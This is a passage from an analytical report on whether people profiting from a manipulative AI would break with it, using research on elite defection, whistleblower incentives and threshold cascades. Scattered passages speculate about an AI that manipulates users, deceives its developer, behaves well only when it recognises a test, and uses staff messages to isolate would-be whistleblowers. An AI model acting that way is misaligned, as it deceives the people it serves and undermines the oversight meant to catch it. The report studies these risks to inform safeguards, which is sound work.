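# Would people who profit from a manipulative AI defect from it?

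## Why rulers need insiders, and who an AI's insiders would be

Political scientists use the term elite defection for an open break with a ruler by someone who has helped keep that ruler in power. These insiders include ministers, party bosses, generals, financiers and anyone else whose office, skill, money or access supports a government. Their departures have often helped to bring autocrats down. Del Río Rodríguez argued in *Should I stay, or should I go?* (2020) that defections to the opposition were crucial to the fall of dictatorships in Mexico, Kenya and Malaysia. In April 2026, Péter Magyar, who had left Hungary's ruling party, defeated it at the polls.

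A similar check might work on an AI. A manipulative AI here means a system that steers people's beliefs or choices toward aims they did not choose, by means they would reject if they saw them. A chatbot would be manipulative if it learned which of a user's fears to stir so that he came to support a new tax without knowing why, but not if it argued openly for the tax. Some people would benefit from a manipulative AI, and some of them would be well placed to stop it. It is much less clear whether they would want to, since they would lose money and standing by doing so.

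### What a ruler gets from insiders

The hope that insiders could stop an AI rests on an old claim that nobody rules without help. Gene Sharp, a theorist of nonviolent resistance, argued in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (1990) that a ruler's power comes from outside the ruler. He listed its sources as people's belief in the ruler's right to command, the number who obey and assist him, their skills and knowledge, their habits of obedience and shared beliefs, material resources such as money and transport, and the punishments he can threaten. Even the punishments depend on helpers to carry them out. Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) describes how Romania's Nicolae Ceaușescu lost such help in December 1989. He ordered the security forces to disperse the crowds, but as the protests spread the army refused to go on using force, and within three days he was under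 arrest.

Insiders supply the concentrated part of this help. They run the ministries and provinces, bring money and voters, keep quiet about what they have seen, and make the government look solid by standing next to the ruler in public.

Losing insiders' support is dangerous for a ruler. Svolik examined the 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 other than through natural death or constitutional procedure. Of the 303 whose manner of fall was clear, insiders removed 205, popular uprisings removed 32, 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

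This is weaker evidence about defection than it looks. The 205 coups include any forced removal by people inside the regime, who may simply want the ruler's job. When Leonid Brezhnev replaced Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, for example, the Soviet system carried on. Similarly, a faction in a company could take control of a manipulative AI from its managers and keep using it. The count also leaves out rulers who lost elections, which is how Magyar won, and it covers only leaders who fell, so it can't show how often insiders stay loyal. Because insiders can remove a leader and keep the system, defection here means only an insider's open break with the side they served, by joining its opponents or disclosing what it hides.

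A defector takes away labour, information and the belief that the ruler is safe. Politicians who defect deprive a dictator of political machinery and policymaking expertise, and they split his vote, as del Río notes in *Strategic Uncertainty and Elite Defections in Electoral Autocracies* (2022). Their information matters because inner circles work in secret, and an insider may know which figures are false and who gave which order. Insiders also have little credible information about one another's loyalty, a condition del Río calls strategic uncertainty, so they all learn something from an open defection. It can signal weakness and embolden the opposition, as Reuter and Szakonyi observe in *Elite Defection under Autocracy* (2019). If enough people leave, the belief that the regime is fragile can become self-fulfilling.

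A withdrawal of labour needs many more people than a disclosure, which may need only one person with proof. Sharp insisted that a withdrawal must be widespread and continue despite punishment, because a ruler can deal with isolated refusers one by one.

That difference matters a lot for AI, because labour is the contribution AI could most readily replace. Even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence step by step as AI takes over their functions, treats this need as one of the things that keep states tied to human interests, and warns that the tie could weaken or even reverse. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), loyal automated armies and bureaucracies would let leaders rely on a much smaller coalition of supporters, and a regime could save a copy of a perfectly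 loyal model and keep restocking its workforce from it. *AI-enabled coups*, an essay on how a small group could use AI to seize power, adds that the new rulers could use AI to replace even the loyal supporters who had helped them.

Svolik calls a human ruler in this position an "established" autocrat, meaning that his allies can no longer credibly threaten him. When such rulers lose power, the cause is usually something other than their allies. A foreign occupier brought down Saddam Hussein, an uprising brought down Muammar Qaddafi, and Stalin died after a stroke.

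The works on AI are forecasts, and today's systems still need people to build the data centres, pay for them and act on the output. But Sharp thought that the more extensive and detailed a ruler's control became, the more helpers it would require, and automation is the obvious way that could change. If it does, strikes by insiders would lose their force first. Disclosure could still do damage, though fewer people would see anything worth disclosing.

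### Why insiders usually stay

Much of the research on defecting politicians concerns electoral autocracies, which hold multi-party elections but tilt them so heavily that the rulers rarely lose. They are the most common form of autocracy today, according to the University of Oslo's *Project Overview* for a study of divided ruling elites. The dominant ruling party in such a regime is called a hegemonic party. Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party was one for decades. Electoral autocracies suit this report's question better than military dictatorships do, because a discontented insider can join a legal opposition without having to plan a coup.

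He also has strong reasons not to join it. Rents are gains that an insider gets only by staying. In a ruling party, they include access to state resources, illicit income and the prospect of higher office. Exit cost is everything an insider loses or suffers by leaving or speaking out, including rents, lawsuits, dismissal, lost friends and, in an autocracy, possibly repression.

Rents can take the form of political influence as well as money. In *Elite Defections and Electoral Defeat*, Brownlee (2012) argues that the ruling parties in Egypt and Malaysia held together by giving influence to disgruntled leaders, who returned to the coalition because it guaranteed them a part in setting the national agenda. Iran had no such party in the 1990s. Brownlee argues that when insiders lack a reliable way to protect their long-term influence, some seek partners in the moderate opposition and strengthen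 long-time activists. The AI counterpart would be a researcher who dislikes what her company is doing but stays because she still has a say in it.

A regime can nearly always offer insiders more than the opposition can, but del Río argues that some defect even when they don't expect the regime to fall. They may want a policy reform, a bigger role in a smaller party, or distance from measures that are ruining their own reputation. *Under pressure?*, a conference paper on defections during mass protests, likewise finds that elites side with protesters when they see a chance to turn the unrest into votes. Insiders can defect for these reasons without a change of heart, but they need somewhere to go. The comparison with AI is weaker here, because an engineer who breaks with a manipulative system may find a rival employer or public sympathy, but no opposition party is waiting to put her at the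 top of its candidate list.

### Leaving, protesting and telling

The usual terms for what discontented members do come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), a study of decline in firms, organisations and states. Exit is leaving without trying to fix the problem, and voice is speaking up in the hope of fixing it. Loyalty is the attachment that can make people stay and argue when they might otherwise leave. For insiders, exit and voice combine into four acts that are easy to confuse.

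| What the insider does | Exit | Voice | What the ruler or company loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resigns quietly | Yes | No | Labour |
| Protests internally | No | Yes, to superiors | Nothing at first |
| Discloses publicly | Sometimes | Yes, to outsiders | Information, and perhaps the look of safety |
| Joins the opponents | Yes | Yes | Labour, information and the look of safety |

Only public disclosure and joining the opponents count as defection. Some researchers who resigned from AI companies in 2026 published letters giving their reasons, but such a letter counts as disclosure only if it reveals something the company was hiding.

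Quiet resignation can help the side that the insider leaves. Hirschman described organisations where departures brought no improvement and protest from within became fatally weak, because the most valuable or quality-conscious members had left first. If the most worried people at an AI company quietly leave one at a time, the company loses the people who would have objected. Many who leave also stop caring. Hirschman wrote that the emigrants who settled America had no thought of improving the places they had left or of fighting them from outside.

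Exit and voice can also work together. In East Germany in 1989, mass flight to the West and growing demonstrations in the cities together brought down the communist regime. Hirschman's framework had not led people to expect this combination, and the 1993 essay *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* set out to explain it. It is therefore unclear whether a wave of departures from an AI company would leave it without internal critics or encourage the remaining ones to speak.

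Loyalty can delay dissent. People who gave up a lot to join a group feel strong pressure to be happy with it, so they put off admitting doubts. Hirschman had in mind immigrants who had cut their ties to the old country. When the doubts become too strong to suppress, people may voice them with unusual force. An engineer who gave up a professorship and moved across the world to join an AI company might also object late but forcefully, though this extrapolates from immigrants and should not carry much weight.

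### Officials, firms and engineers

An AI's equivalent of the ruling party's inner circle would be the officials, firms and engineers whose income, power or daily work depends on the system.

Officials use the AI to govern. The head of a benefits agency, for example, might use it to sort claims and write to claimants. She may have the legal right to switch it off, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how an organisation can keep its legal authority and physical access and still find it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. Switching the system off would then be hard partly because claims would go unpaid. Independent fallback systems, staff who still know the work and a rehearsed changeover would all make it easier.

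Firms build the system, sell it or buy it. An insurer is a buyer if it sells policies through a chatbot that runs on a model rented from an AI developer. It has few suppliers to choose from. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of companies' use of language models through programming interfaces. The insurer can still switch suppliers, and Hirschman remarked that Americans tend to be satisfied with a market of two or three giants as long as customers can switch between them. But switching is a very mild form of exit, because the old supplier loses an account and nobody else learns anything unless the insurer says why it left.

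Engineers train and run the system. A typical engineer might spend her days reading records of the model's behaviour and hold company shares that she forfeits if she leaves before a set date. She has less authority than the agency head and far less money than the insurer, but she is the most likely of the three to see the manipulation directly.

It also matters whom the insiders would be defecting from. An AI could serve a human master, such as a company or a head of government. *AI-enabled coups* describes systems with secret loyalties, which would pretend to put the law first while advancing the interests of a small group. Defecting from such a system is close to ordinary elite defection, because the people behind it can pay insiders, make them promises and punish them. An AI might instead pursue aims that nobody gave it. Its insiders could then be helping it unknowingly, and it might have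 deceived its own developer too.

Most of the analysis below depends on three things: an insider's rents, what they would lose by leaving, and their access to evidence. The first two overlap, but people with equal rents can lose very different amounts by leaving. Reuter and Szakonyi found that Russian ruling-party candidates with personal followings and business connections were the most likely to defect, because they could pursue their goals without the regime. A sought-after engineer may resemble these candidates more than a career official does.

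Researchers who study ruling parties pay less attention to evidence, since a minister who joins the opposition can take his voters along without proving anything. Evidence is central with a manipulative AI, because manipulation works by staying hidden. An insider who suspects it has to convince people the AI may already have influenced, and she may have been a target herself.

All of this is hypothetical, because no AI has ruled by manipulation and then lost its human allies. The closest real behaviour is whistleblowing, in which an insider reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. A manipulative AI's insiders would stand to lose similar things and would also need proof, but whistleblowers can appeal to someone independent, at least in countries with working courts. Dictatorships have no independent authority that can enforce agreements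 between the ruler and his allies. Svolik regards this as one of their two defining features, along with the constant possibility of violence. An engineer who reported a manipulative AI today could turn to a judge or a regulator. If they had come to rely on the same AI, her position would be much closer to that of a dictator's ally.

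## Models of the choice to stay or leave

An insider who could expose a manipulative AI has to weigh what disclosure might achieve against what it would cost. A short inequality makes the weighing explicit. It is a deliberate simplification with made-up numbers, and nobody decides such things by arithmetic, but it helps to show which changes could turn a silent insider into a defector. The insider discloses if

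D × V > (S − O) + K

D is how much her disclosure would raise the chance of stopping the system, and V is the value she puts on stopping it. S is the value of staying, O is the value of her best outside job, and K is the retaliation she expects. The right-hand side is her exit cost, where S − O is the rents she would give up minus what she could earn elsewhere.

### A worked example

Suppose an engineer would give up five years of her current pay to be certain of stopping the system, so V = 5. Staying is worth 1.5 years' pay more to her than the best outside job, and she expects retaliation to cost her the equivalent of another year's pay. Her exit cost is then 2.5, so she will speak only if doing so raises the chance of stopping the system by more than 50 percentage points (D > 0.5).

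Now suppose a new law lets her recover most of what retaliation would cost, which cuts K to 0.2 and lowers her exit cost from 2.5 to 1.7. D = 0.4 is then enough for her to speak up, because 0.4 × 5 is 2.0, which exceeds 1.7. Without the law she would have kept quiet, because 2.0 is less than 2.5.

Stronger evidence raises the other side of the inequality. If she has only a hunch, D might be 0.2, which makes disclosure worth 1.0 to her. She wouldn't speak even with perfect legal protection, since the rents alone come to 1.5. If she can copy test records that show the manipulation, D might rise to 0.6, and she would speak with no legal protection at all (3.0 against 2.5). The law in this example therefore changes the decision only for people whose D lies between 0.34 and 0.5.

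Anonymity reduces both the rents an insider stands to lose and the retaliation she can expect, because she incurs the exit cost only if her employer identifies her. But an anonymous report may convince fewer people, which would lower D.

| What changes | Expected exit cost | D she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (V = 5, S − O = 1.5, K = 1) | 2.5 | Above 0.5 |
| A law cuts K to 0.2 | 1.7 | Above 0.34 |
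| A law removes K entirely | 1.5 | Above 0.3 |
| She reports anonymously, with an even chance of exposure | 1.25 | Above 0.25 |
| She cares half as much, so V = 2.5 | 2.5 | Above 1, which is impossible |

The inequality leaves out the time it takes to collect evidence. Iwasaki (2025) models an employee and a corporation, and assumes that an outside agency demands stronger proof than the company's compliance department. Regulators reserve their limited resources for the most credible cases (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting*). An employee who notices a crime early often can't meet that standard yet. If the damage grows while she gathers proof, she may prefer to report internally first and go outside only if nobody responds. At an AI company this order could backfire, because managers would learn from an internal report whose access to the records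 to cut off.

A dictator can pay insiders more, which raises S, or threaten them, which raises K. V and D depend partly on the insider's own judgement, which a manipulative AI could also influence in a way that a dictator mostly can't. If the AI convinced her that it did little harm, or that nobody would believe her, she would stay silent without a bribe or a threat.

### Promises that a ruler cannot make binding

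Much of what an insider gains by staying lies in the future, so S is a forecast. A ruler who needs her loyalty today may have no reason to reward it later, and she knows this. He therefore cannot make a believable promise to reward her, which political scientists call the commitment problem.

*Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* (Magaloni, 2008) models the problem as a short game. A potential rival first decides whether to build a subversive organisation or invest his efforts in the regime. The dictator then decides whether to offer him a concession, and the rival decides whether to rebel. Magaloni argued that neither side has a reason to keep the kind of bargain described in earlier theories, in which dictators buy rivals off with seats in a legislature or private payments.

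For example, suppose that ruling the country is worth 10 and the concession is worth 2. If the rival stays loyal and builds nothing, the dictator keeps 8 if he pays him and 10 if he doesn't. The rival has no means of overthrowing him, so the dictator doesn't pay, and the rival gets nothing for his loyalty. Now suppose the rival spends 1 on an organisation that gives him control of a fifth of what ruling is worth. He comes out 1 ahead even if he never rebels. If the organisation also gives him an even chance of seizing power, and rebelling costs another 1, he can expect to gain 3 from rebelling, after both costs. Paying him 2 on the spot would not prevent a rebellion, because he could take the money and rebel anyway. The dictator therefore has no reason to pay the rival in either case, and the rival has a reason to build the organisation.

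Magaloni's solution is a ruling party that controls appointments and that people expect to last. A member who gets nothing this year may still stay if he expects a series of better offices later and the whole career is worth more than what he could gain from a plot. The dictator makes the promise of later offices believable by giving up his absolute power over appointments. He can still purge members who grow too strong, but if he does it too often, the others stop believing the promise. Magaloni found that among autocracies between 1950 and 2000, party regimes were more stable than military ones, as the theory predicts, although they may also have lasted longer for other reasons.

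Boix and Svolik (2009) point out that courts can't enforce the division of spoils in a dictatorship, because a court able to do so would itself be a check on the dictator's power. Their later paper, *The foundations of limited authoritarian government* (2013), adds that parties and councils help only while the dictator's allies can credibly threaten to rebel. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) likewise argue that a deal shares power only if it makes breaking the deal harmful to the ruler.

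In the inequality, doubts about future rents lower S. Suppose the engineer's employer has promised her rewards worth 4, and her best outside job is worth 2.5. If she thinks there is a three-in-four chance the company will pay, S falls to 3. She now gives up only 0.5 by leaving, and with K = 1 she needs D above 0.3 instead of 0.5. This matches the prediction Reuter and Szakonyi tested on Russian candidates, that insiders defect when they are unsure of their spoils.

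This effect is limited, though. If she puts the chance of payment at one half, staying is worth 2, which is less than the outside job, so she will leave whatever she thinks of the AI. She then chooses between resigning quietly and resigning with a disclosure. The lost rents no longer affect that choice, but the retaliation does, so she still needs D above 0.2 to disclose, and further doubts about the company's promises don't lower that threshold. Broken promises should therefore lead to departures more readily than to disclosures. The two are more closely linked for a politician, because he often leaves the ruling party to join its opponents.

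### Whether a company or an AI has the same weakness

A company that pays in shares mostly avoids the commitment problem over pay. Shares typically vest, or become the employee's property, in instalments, and she can sue if the company withholds them. She can therefore rely on a promise of future shares much more than a minister can rely on a dictator's word, which helps to keep her at the company. Once shares have vested, she no longer has to stay for them, unless the company's terms let it take vested shares back from people who leave, as OpenAI's once did.

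Even vested shares, which nobody can take away, may keep her quiet, because their price depends on the company. If she owns vested shares worth three years' pay, and stopping the AI would make them worthless, success is worth 2 to her instead of 5. That is less than an exit cost of 2.5, so no amount of evidence would persuade her to defect. A dictator's minister is in a similar position if his wealth is in businesses that would fail with the regime.

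Companies also make promises that no court is likely to enforce. A manager may tell a researcher that her team will have a say in which models the company releases, or that the company will stop if its tests find something alarming. If he breaks that promise, she has a much weaker legal case than if he had withheld her shares. For people who stay mainly to have influence, the commitment problem could be as serious at a company as in a ruling party.

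An AI that made promises on its own behalf would find it harder to make them credible. Its allies couldn't sue it, and its developer might replace it with a version that had other aims. It would also have little reason to keep paying people once it no longer needed them. If Boix and Svolik are right that bargains last only while allies can threaten rebellion, automation would undermine the AI's promises by making the allies dispensable. Allies who foresaw this would break with the AI early, while their departure could still hurt it.

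People who profit from a manipulative AI may not defect, for two reasons. They would probably work for it through a company or a government, so their salaries and contracts would look as secure as anyone else's. And to see the risk in staying, they would have to anticipate the AI's intentions, which a manipulative system would be well placed to obscure. An AI might even seem more trustworthy than a dictator, because engineers can test its behaviour in thousands of simulated situations, although good behaviour in a test wouldn't prove much if the system could recognise the test.

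### How one departure can start many, or none

So far the engineer has decided alone, but both K and D depend on what her colleagues do. A company can sue one person more easily than fifty, and a second witness makes the first more believable.

The standard model of this choice comes from Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before he does, the point at which the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks for him. Granovetter's main example was a riot, but he also applied the idea to strikes, where he expected untenured teachers to have higher thresholds than tenured ones.

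The inequality implies a threshold for how many colleagues must disclose before someone joins them. Suppose the company's total retaliation is fixed at 1 and spread evenly over everyone who discloses. If the engineer with D = 0.4 and rents of 1.5 goes first, her total cost is 2.5, which exceeds the 2.0 on the other side of the inequality, so she stays silent. After one colleague has disclosed, her share of the retaliation is 0.5 and the two sides are equal, so she is undecided. After two have disclosed, her share is a third and her total cost is about 1.83, so she discloses, which makes her threshold two.

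Suppose ten people in a department have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The person with threshold 0 leaves unprompted. That departure is enough for the person with threshold 1 to leave, those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and the defection cascade continues until everyone has left. But if the second person's threshold were 2 instead of 1, only the first person would leave, because nobody else would follow a single departure.

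Granovetter's own version had a hundred people and the same result. He also gave the general rule. If F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) is the share who have acted by time t, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the process stops when F(r) = r. In the altered department it stops at one tenth, because exactly one person in ten has a threshold of one departure or fewer, and she has already gone.

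The two departments are almost identical, but an observer who saw only the outcomes would badly misjudge both. Granovetter imagined newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in one case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the other. The same caution applies to AI companies. If one researcher resigns in protest and nobody follows, her colleagues may be content, or several of them may be waiting for one more person to leave. A mass walkout wouldn't prove that everyone was outraged.

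People also hide what they would be willing to do. *Now out of Never* (Kuran, 1991) uses this to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised even those who took part. People concealed their dislike of their governments and so misled one another about how weak those governments were. Opposition could then grow explosively once enough people lost their fear of speaking. Kuran had already argued in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) that a seemingly unshakeable government can lose its support after a slight rise in the apparent size of the opposition, even one caused by a trivial event.

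The theory explains 1989 persuasively but is hard to test. It predicts that revolutions will keep surprising people, so a failure to foresee one counts in its favour. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) simulated the theory on a computer to examine when cascades become more or less likely. Simulations can check whether the theory's logic is consistent, but not whether East Germans reasoned as it assumes.

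The fragility of cascades is also open to dispute. In Granovetter's model, people follow their thresholds exactly and never act if they are even one person short. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) adds chance, so someone just short of her threshold sometimes acts anyway. In a group of a hundred, at the lower of the paper's two main noise levels, a person who needs to see two others act but sees only one has about a 45% chance of acting in any given round. Small gaps between people's thresholds therefore matter much less. Chance could even start a cascade in a group where nobody was willing to go first, and these effects grew with group size.

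This makes a single missing person less decisive than the ten-person example suggests, especially in a large company. But people in the model can act in every round and change their minds afterwards. A disclosure is hard to take back, so insiders are likely to be more careful than the people in the model.

Both models also hold thresholds fixed, while a real company would respond to the first departure. In the department of ten, a pay rise for the person who would leave second might be enough to keep all nine of the remaining staff. A manipulative AI with access to the staff's messages could perhaps work out who that person was, and could make the others believe that they were alone in their doubts. This is speculative, but Kuran's mechanism depends entirely on what people believe about one another, and such a system would be good at changing those beliefs.

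### Office for oneself, safety for everyone

The two kinds of defector differ most in who benefits from their defection. A politician who leaves a ruling party may win office for himself, as Raila Odinga hoped to when his new allies in Kenya promised him the post of prime minister. An engineer who exposes a manipulative AI mostly produces a benefit that everyone shares, including colleagues who kept quiet.

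A politician can therefore defect without caring about the public. If he faces the engineer's original exit cost of 2.5 and has a 40% chance of winning an office worth eight years' pay, the gamble is worth 3.2 to him, which exceeds the exit cost even if V is zero. An engineer for whom V is zero never speaks unless he has something else to gain.

Everyone gains if a bad government falls, but each rebel bears his own risks, so a self-interested person would leave the rebelling to others. Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït (2024), in *Revolutions and rational choice*, trace this paradox to the economists Mancur Olson and Gordon Tullock and review fifty years of proposed solutions. Tullock argued that people rebel for private gain and that any public benefit is a by-product. *Understanding the timing and outcome of the Russian Revolution* (2025) applies his theory to Russia, where economic development,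 public finances and the distribution of income were all improving as the revolution approached. One case can't settle whether Tullock was right, but if he was, growing harm from a manipulative AI would not by itself turn insiders against it.

Free-riding can keep even people who care from speaking. The engineer whom the law protects, with K = 0.2 and D = 0.4, speaks if she alone has proof, because her gain from speaking, 2.0, exceeds 1.7. If a colleague has the same proof, and one disclosure does as much good as two, hers matters only if he stays silent. If she thinks there is a 15% chance that he will speak, her gain falls to 85% of 2.0, which is 1.7. If she thinks the chance is any higher, she waits.

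The problem gets worse when more people have the proof. Suppose ten engineers have it, all reason this way, and all are equally likely to speak. Speaking and staying silent are equally good options for each engineer only when each speaks with a probability of just under 2%, which leaves about a 17% chance that anyone speaks. A single engineer in the same position would certainly speak. The ten could avoid this problem if they all knew whose job it was to speak, for instance because one of them had signed the safety report.

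This is the reverse of a cascade, in which each person who acts makes the others bolder. Which pattern applies depends largely on whether one disclosure is enough. If a single document would prove the case, everyone has a reason to wait for somebody else to leak it. Testimony that needs corroboration becomes stronger with each additional witness, and a withdrawal of labour becomes more effective with each person who joins.

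### Private gains from speaking out

People who disclose can also gain privately, so the contrast between selfish politicians and selfless engineers is overstated. Some legal systems pay rewards, and a whistleblower may win public admiration or have a clear conscience.

In the model, an engineer who speaks out of conscience gets the satisfaction of having done the right thing whether or not she succeeds, but she doesn't get it if a colleague speaks instead. If that satisfaction is worth 0.6 to the engineer with D = 0.4 and K = 1, she speaks, since 2.6 exceeds 2.5. If it is worth more than her exit cost, she speaks even when she expects to achieve nothing. Iwasaki counts feelings of guilt and virtue among employees' motives, and treats them as one reason people tend to report internally before they go outside.

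Some evidence suggests that moral motives are common. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* reports on survey data from more than 42,000 US government employees, in which moral concerns predicted whistleblowing better than fear of reprisal did. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found apparent moral motives in at least 87% of its cases. But all 30 people had spoken out and succeeded, so the figure is weak evidence of how many others had the same scruples and kept quiet.

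Money is easier for a government to supply. A reward that the engineer receives only if her disclosure succeeds adds to V. With D = 0.4 and K = 1, she would need a little more than 1.25 years' pay. *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (Givati, 2015) allows for the drawback that rewards may tempt employees to invent violations. False reports would also hurt honest insiders if they made officials slower to believe anyone. Public opinion may matter too, and *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) studies how expected approval or disapproval combines with money.

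Some insiders are reluctant to defect because they are guilty themselves. The best witnesses to a secret crime often took part in it, and *Whistle Blowing*, which models rewards under the US False Claims Act, notes that they may need immunity as well as money. An engineer who trained a system to manipulate people might be in that position, in which case K would include punishment for what she had done.

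A job offer from a rival firm raises O, so she gives up less by leaving, but she can accept it without disclosing anything. The rival might even prefer someone discreet. The job is a private gain from disclosure only if the rival wants her because she spoke out, perhaps to advertise its own honesty.

The same policy can work well on one insider and badly on another because their motives differ. Heyes and Kapur (2009), in *An economic model of whistle-blower policy*, turned competing psychological theories of whistleblowing into different rules of behaviour and worked out the best policy for each. That policy varied with the motive, but it generally did not impose the largest possible penalties or pursue every tip, even when pursuing a tip cost nothing. Arce, in *Corporate Virtue*, also finds that the extent of wrongdoing and the proportionality of punishment depend partly on why people report,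 for instance to keep their integrity or to avoid complicity.

Three hypothetical engineers might have different reasons for reporting a manipulative AI. One wants a clear conscience and will report regardless of what the regulator does next. Another wants the AI stopped, so she reports only if she expects the regulator to act. The third has a grudge against the company and might file a flimsy complaint if it could lead to an enormous fine. The same fine might deter someone who wants the manipulation to end but doesn't want her friends to lose their jobs. A government that designed its AI whistleblower rules around rewards alone would be relying on one kind of insider.

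### Somebody has to receive the defection

A defection achieves little unless someone outside can use it. An opposition party can use a defecting minister almost at once. Magaloni argues that legal opposition parties strengthen insiders' bargaining position even when nobody leaves. A discontented insider who can join or found another party doesn't have to resort to violence or illegal organising, as he would if only one party were legal, so the dictator has to offer him more to keep him. A regulator that companies took seriously might similarly give an AI company more reason to listen to its internal critics, because they could take their concerns to the regulator.

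Those who might receive a disclosure about AI are less well placed to act on it. A newspaper can publish on less proof than a prosecutor needs, but it can't order a company to switch anything off. A rival firm could win customers from the scandal, though it may hesitate if its own product works the same way. A regulator has the power to act but needs staff who can assess technical evidence. Beri and Baker argue that an office for AI whistleblowers would need enough staff and money to process tips, partly because handling them well attracts more. In many of their cases, the whistleblower had to overcome doubts that anyone would act.

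That distrust lowers D. Suppose the engineer has an 80% chance of convincing a regulator, and a convinced regulator has a 50% chance of stopping the system. D is then 0.4, as in the example where legal protection was enough. If the regulator has come to depend on the same AI and, once convinced, has only a 20% chance of stopping it, D falls to 0.16. Disclosure is then worth 0.8 to her, less than her rents of 1.5, so she would stay silent even if the law had removed every risk of retaliation.

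## Statistical studies of defection from ruling parties

If the inequality is roughly right, insiders should leave when they gain less by staying, when they have somewhere else to go and when leaving is safe. Political scientists have tested versions of these predictions on the careers of tens of thousands of politicians in electoral autocracies, and they largely agree about when insiders leave. It is harder to tell whether departures bring rulers down or whether insiders mostly leave rulers who are already failing. If they mostly leave failing rulers, a manipulative AI that stayed profitable might keep most of its allies however much harm it did.

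### Bad economic years

In *Economic Performance and Elite Defection from Hegemonic Parties*, Reuter and Gandhi (2010) studied 227 elections for chief executive under hegemonic parties between 1946 and 2004. They found that prominent members became more likely to break with the ruling party as the economy weakened.

In parliamentary systems the researchers couldn't trace every candidate, so they counted a defection if the founder or leader of an opposition party had belonged to the ruling party before the election. They left out anyone the party had expelled. They acknowledge that this probably misses some politicians who provoked their own expulsion, but including them would have meant including the victims of purges too. A count of defectors from AI companies would have the same problem, because a company can dismiss a critic before she decides whether to go public.

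The result was much the same when Reuter and Gandhi used the previous year's growth or average growth over the party's life. The party's age and the size of its majority made little difference. Income per head didn't predict defection, so insiders seem to respond to economic decline rather than poverty itself.

A shrinking economy could lead insiders to defect in two ways. It leaves the ruler with less to hand out, which lowers the value of staying. It also angers voters, which gives an ambitious minister a platform to run on. Reuter and Gandhi emphasise the platform, but only the shrinking rewards have an obvious equivalent at an AI company. A fall in profits would make an engineer's shares less valuable, but she would have no voters to appeal to.

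Reuter and Gandhi describe two cases in detail. In Zimbabwe, Simba Makoni, a senior figure in the ruling party, challenged President Robert Mugabe in the 2008 election, a few months after the currency had fallen to four million to the US dollar. The cause of the defections is less clear in the other case, Turkey in 1955. The ruling Democratic Party had won 93% of the seats in parliament, but some of its members left to form the Freedom Party weeks after riots in Istanbul that Reuter and Gandhi attribute to the economic crisis. The government was also becoming more authoritarian, and they concede that it is difficult to know whether this or the crisis drove the defectors out. The new party won 3.7% of the vote in 1957 and merged with the main opposition a few months later.

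Reuter and Gandhi note that earlier research by Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman found no link between crisis and defection in the dominant-party regimes of Mexico and Taiwan, although it found plenty of evidence for one in Latin American military regimes. Reuter and Gandhi's larger sample of some sixty parties is a better guide to the average, but Mexico and Taiwan may be exceptions.

Rulers might also have distorted the sample by cancelling elections in which they expected defections, but this seems to have been rare. Reuter and Gandhi found only four cancellations of scheduled elections in Africa.

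### Who left United Russia

Reuter and Szakonyi followed individual politicians, so they could study who defects as well as when. They started with 19,131 candidacies in regional elections for United Russia, the country's ruling party, and kept only those where the candidate ran for the regional legislature again within six years. They counted candidates as defectors if they ran the second time as independents or for another party. After excluding 21 probable expulsions, they had 4,291 cases, and 320 of these (7.5%) were defections.

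Their appendix gives estimates of how much various circumstances changed the chance of defecting, with the other factors in the model held constant.

| Circumstance | Change in the chance of defecting |
|---|---|
| Candidate won the first election | 9 to 10 percentage points lower |
| Candidate had earlier won a seat as an independent | About 4 points higher |
| Candidate ran a firm | About 2 points higher |
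| Region was an ethnic republic | About 3 points higher |
| Opposition held a further tenth of the legislature's leadership posts | About 1 point higher |
| Regional growth was five points lower | 1 to 1.5 points higher |

Winning the first election had the largest effect on whether candidates defected, and this effect was larger than the overall rate of defection. Candidates who already had a seat mostly stayed with the party they had won it with.

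The result for leadership posts suggests that buying off opponents can weaken loyalty within the ruling party. A committee chairmanship given to an opposition deputy can't go to a loyal one, so the concession gives ruling-party members a reason to doubt that they will be rewarded. Reuter and Szakonyi regard this as a general dilemma for autocrats, because many steps that protect them from one threat increase the risk of defection.

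Ethnic republics are regions named after a non-Russian people. The study uses them as a rough measure of personal rule, because their leaders have tended to hand out jobs through personal ties. Where one man decides who gets what, party membership is a poor guarantee of future rewards, and the commitment problem is worse. The pattern was the same when the measure was instead a survey that asked experts how many senior posts a new governor fills with his own supporters.

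Like former independents and heads of firms, candidates who had campaigned in their own district could manage better without the party than those who relied on a place on its list. In the study's main comparison, district candidates had an estimated 12% chance of defecting, compared with 2.5% for the rest, but other versions of the analysis give a much smaller gap, often three or four percentage points. Defections were also more common where firms connected to United Russia had become less profitable. This suggests that some businessmen had stayed in the party for the profits, and that business ties did not always make people independent of it.

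Fear seems to have mattered less than reward, at least on the available measures. Defections were somewhat rarer in regions with less press freedom and in regions where prosecutors had targeted civil organisations, but chance could explain both differences. These are crude measures of what a particular politician had to fear, so they are weak evidence about the effect of retaliation aimed personally at an engineer.

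The study's biggest gap is people who left politics quietly. The sample excludes more than three-quarters of the United Russia candidacies because the candidate didn't run again. Some of these people had lost, retired or moved to a better job, and others may have been disgusted with the party. The study compares open defectors with people who ran again for United Russia, so it can't show what makes a discontented insider speak out rather than leave quietly, which is the choice that matters most in the case of a manipulative AI.

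### What insiders know about one another

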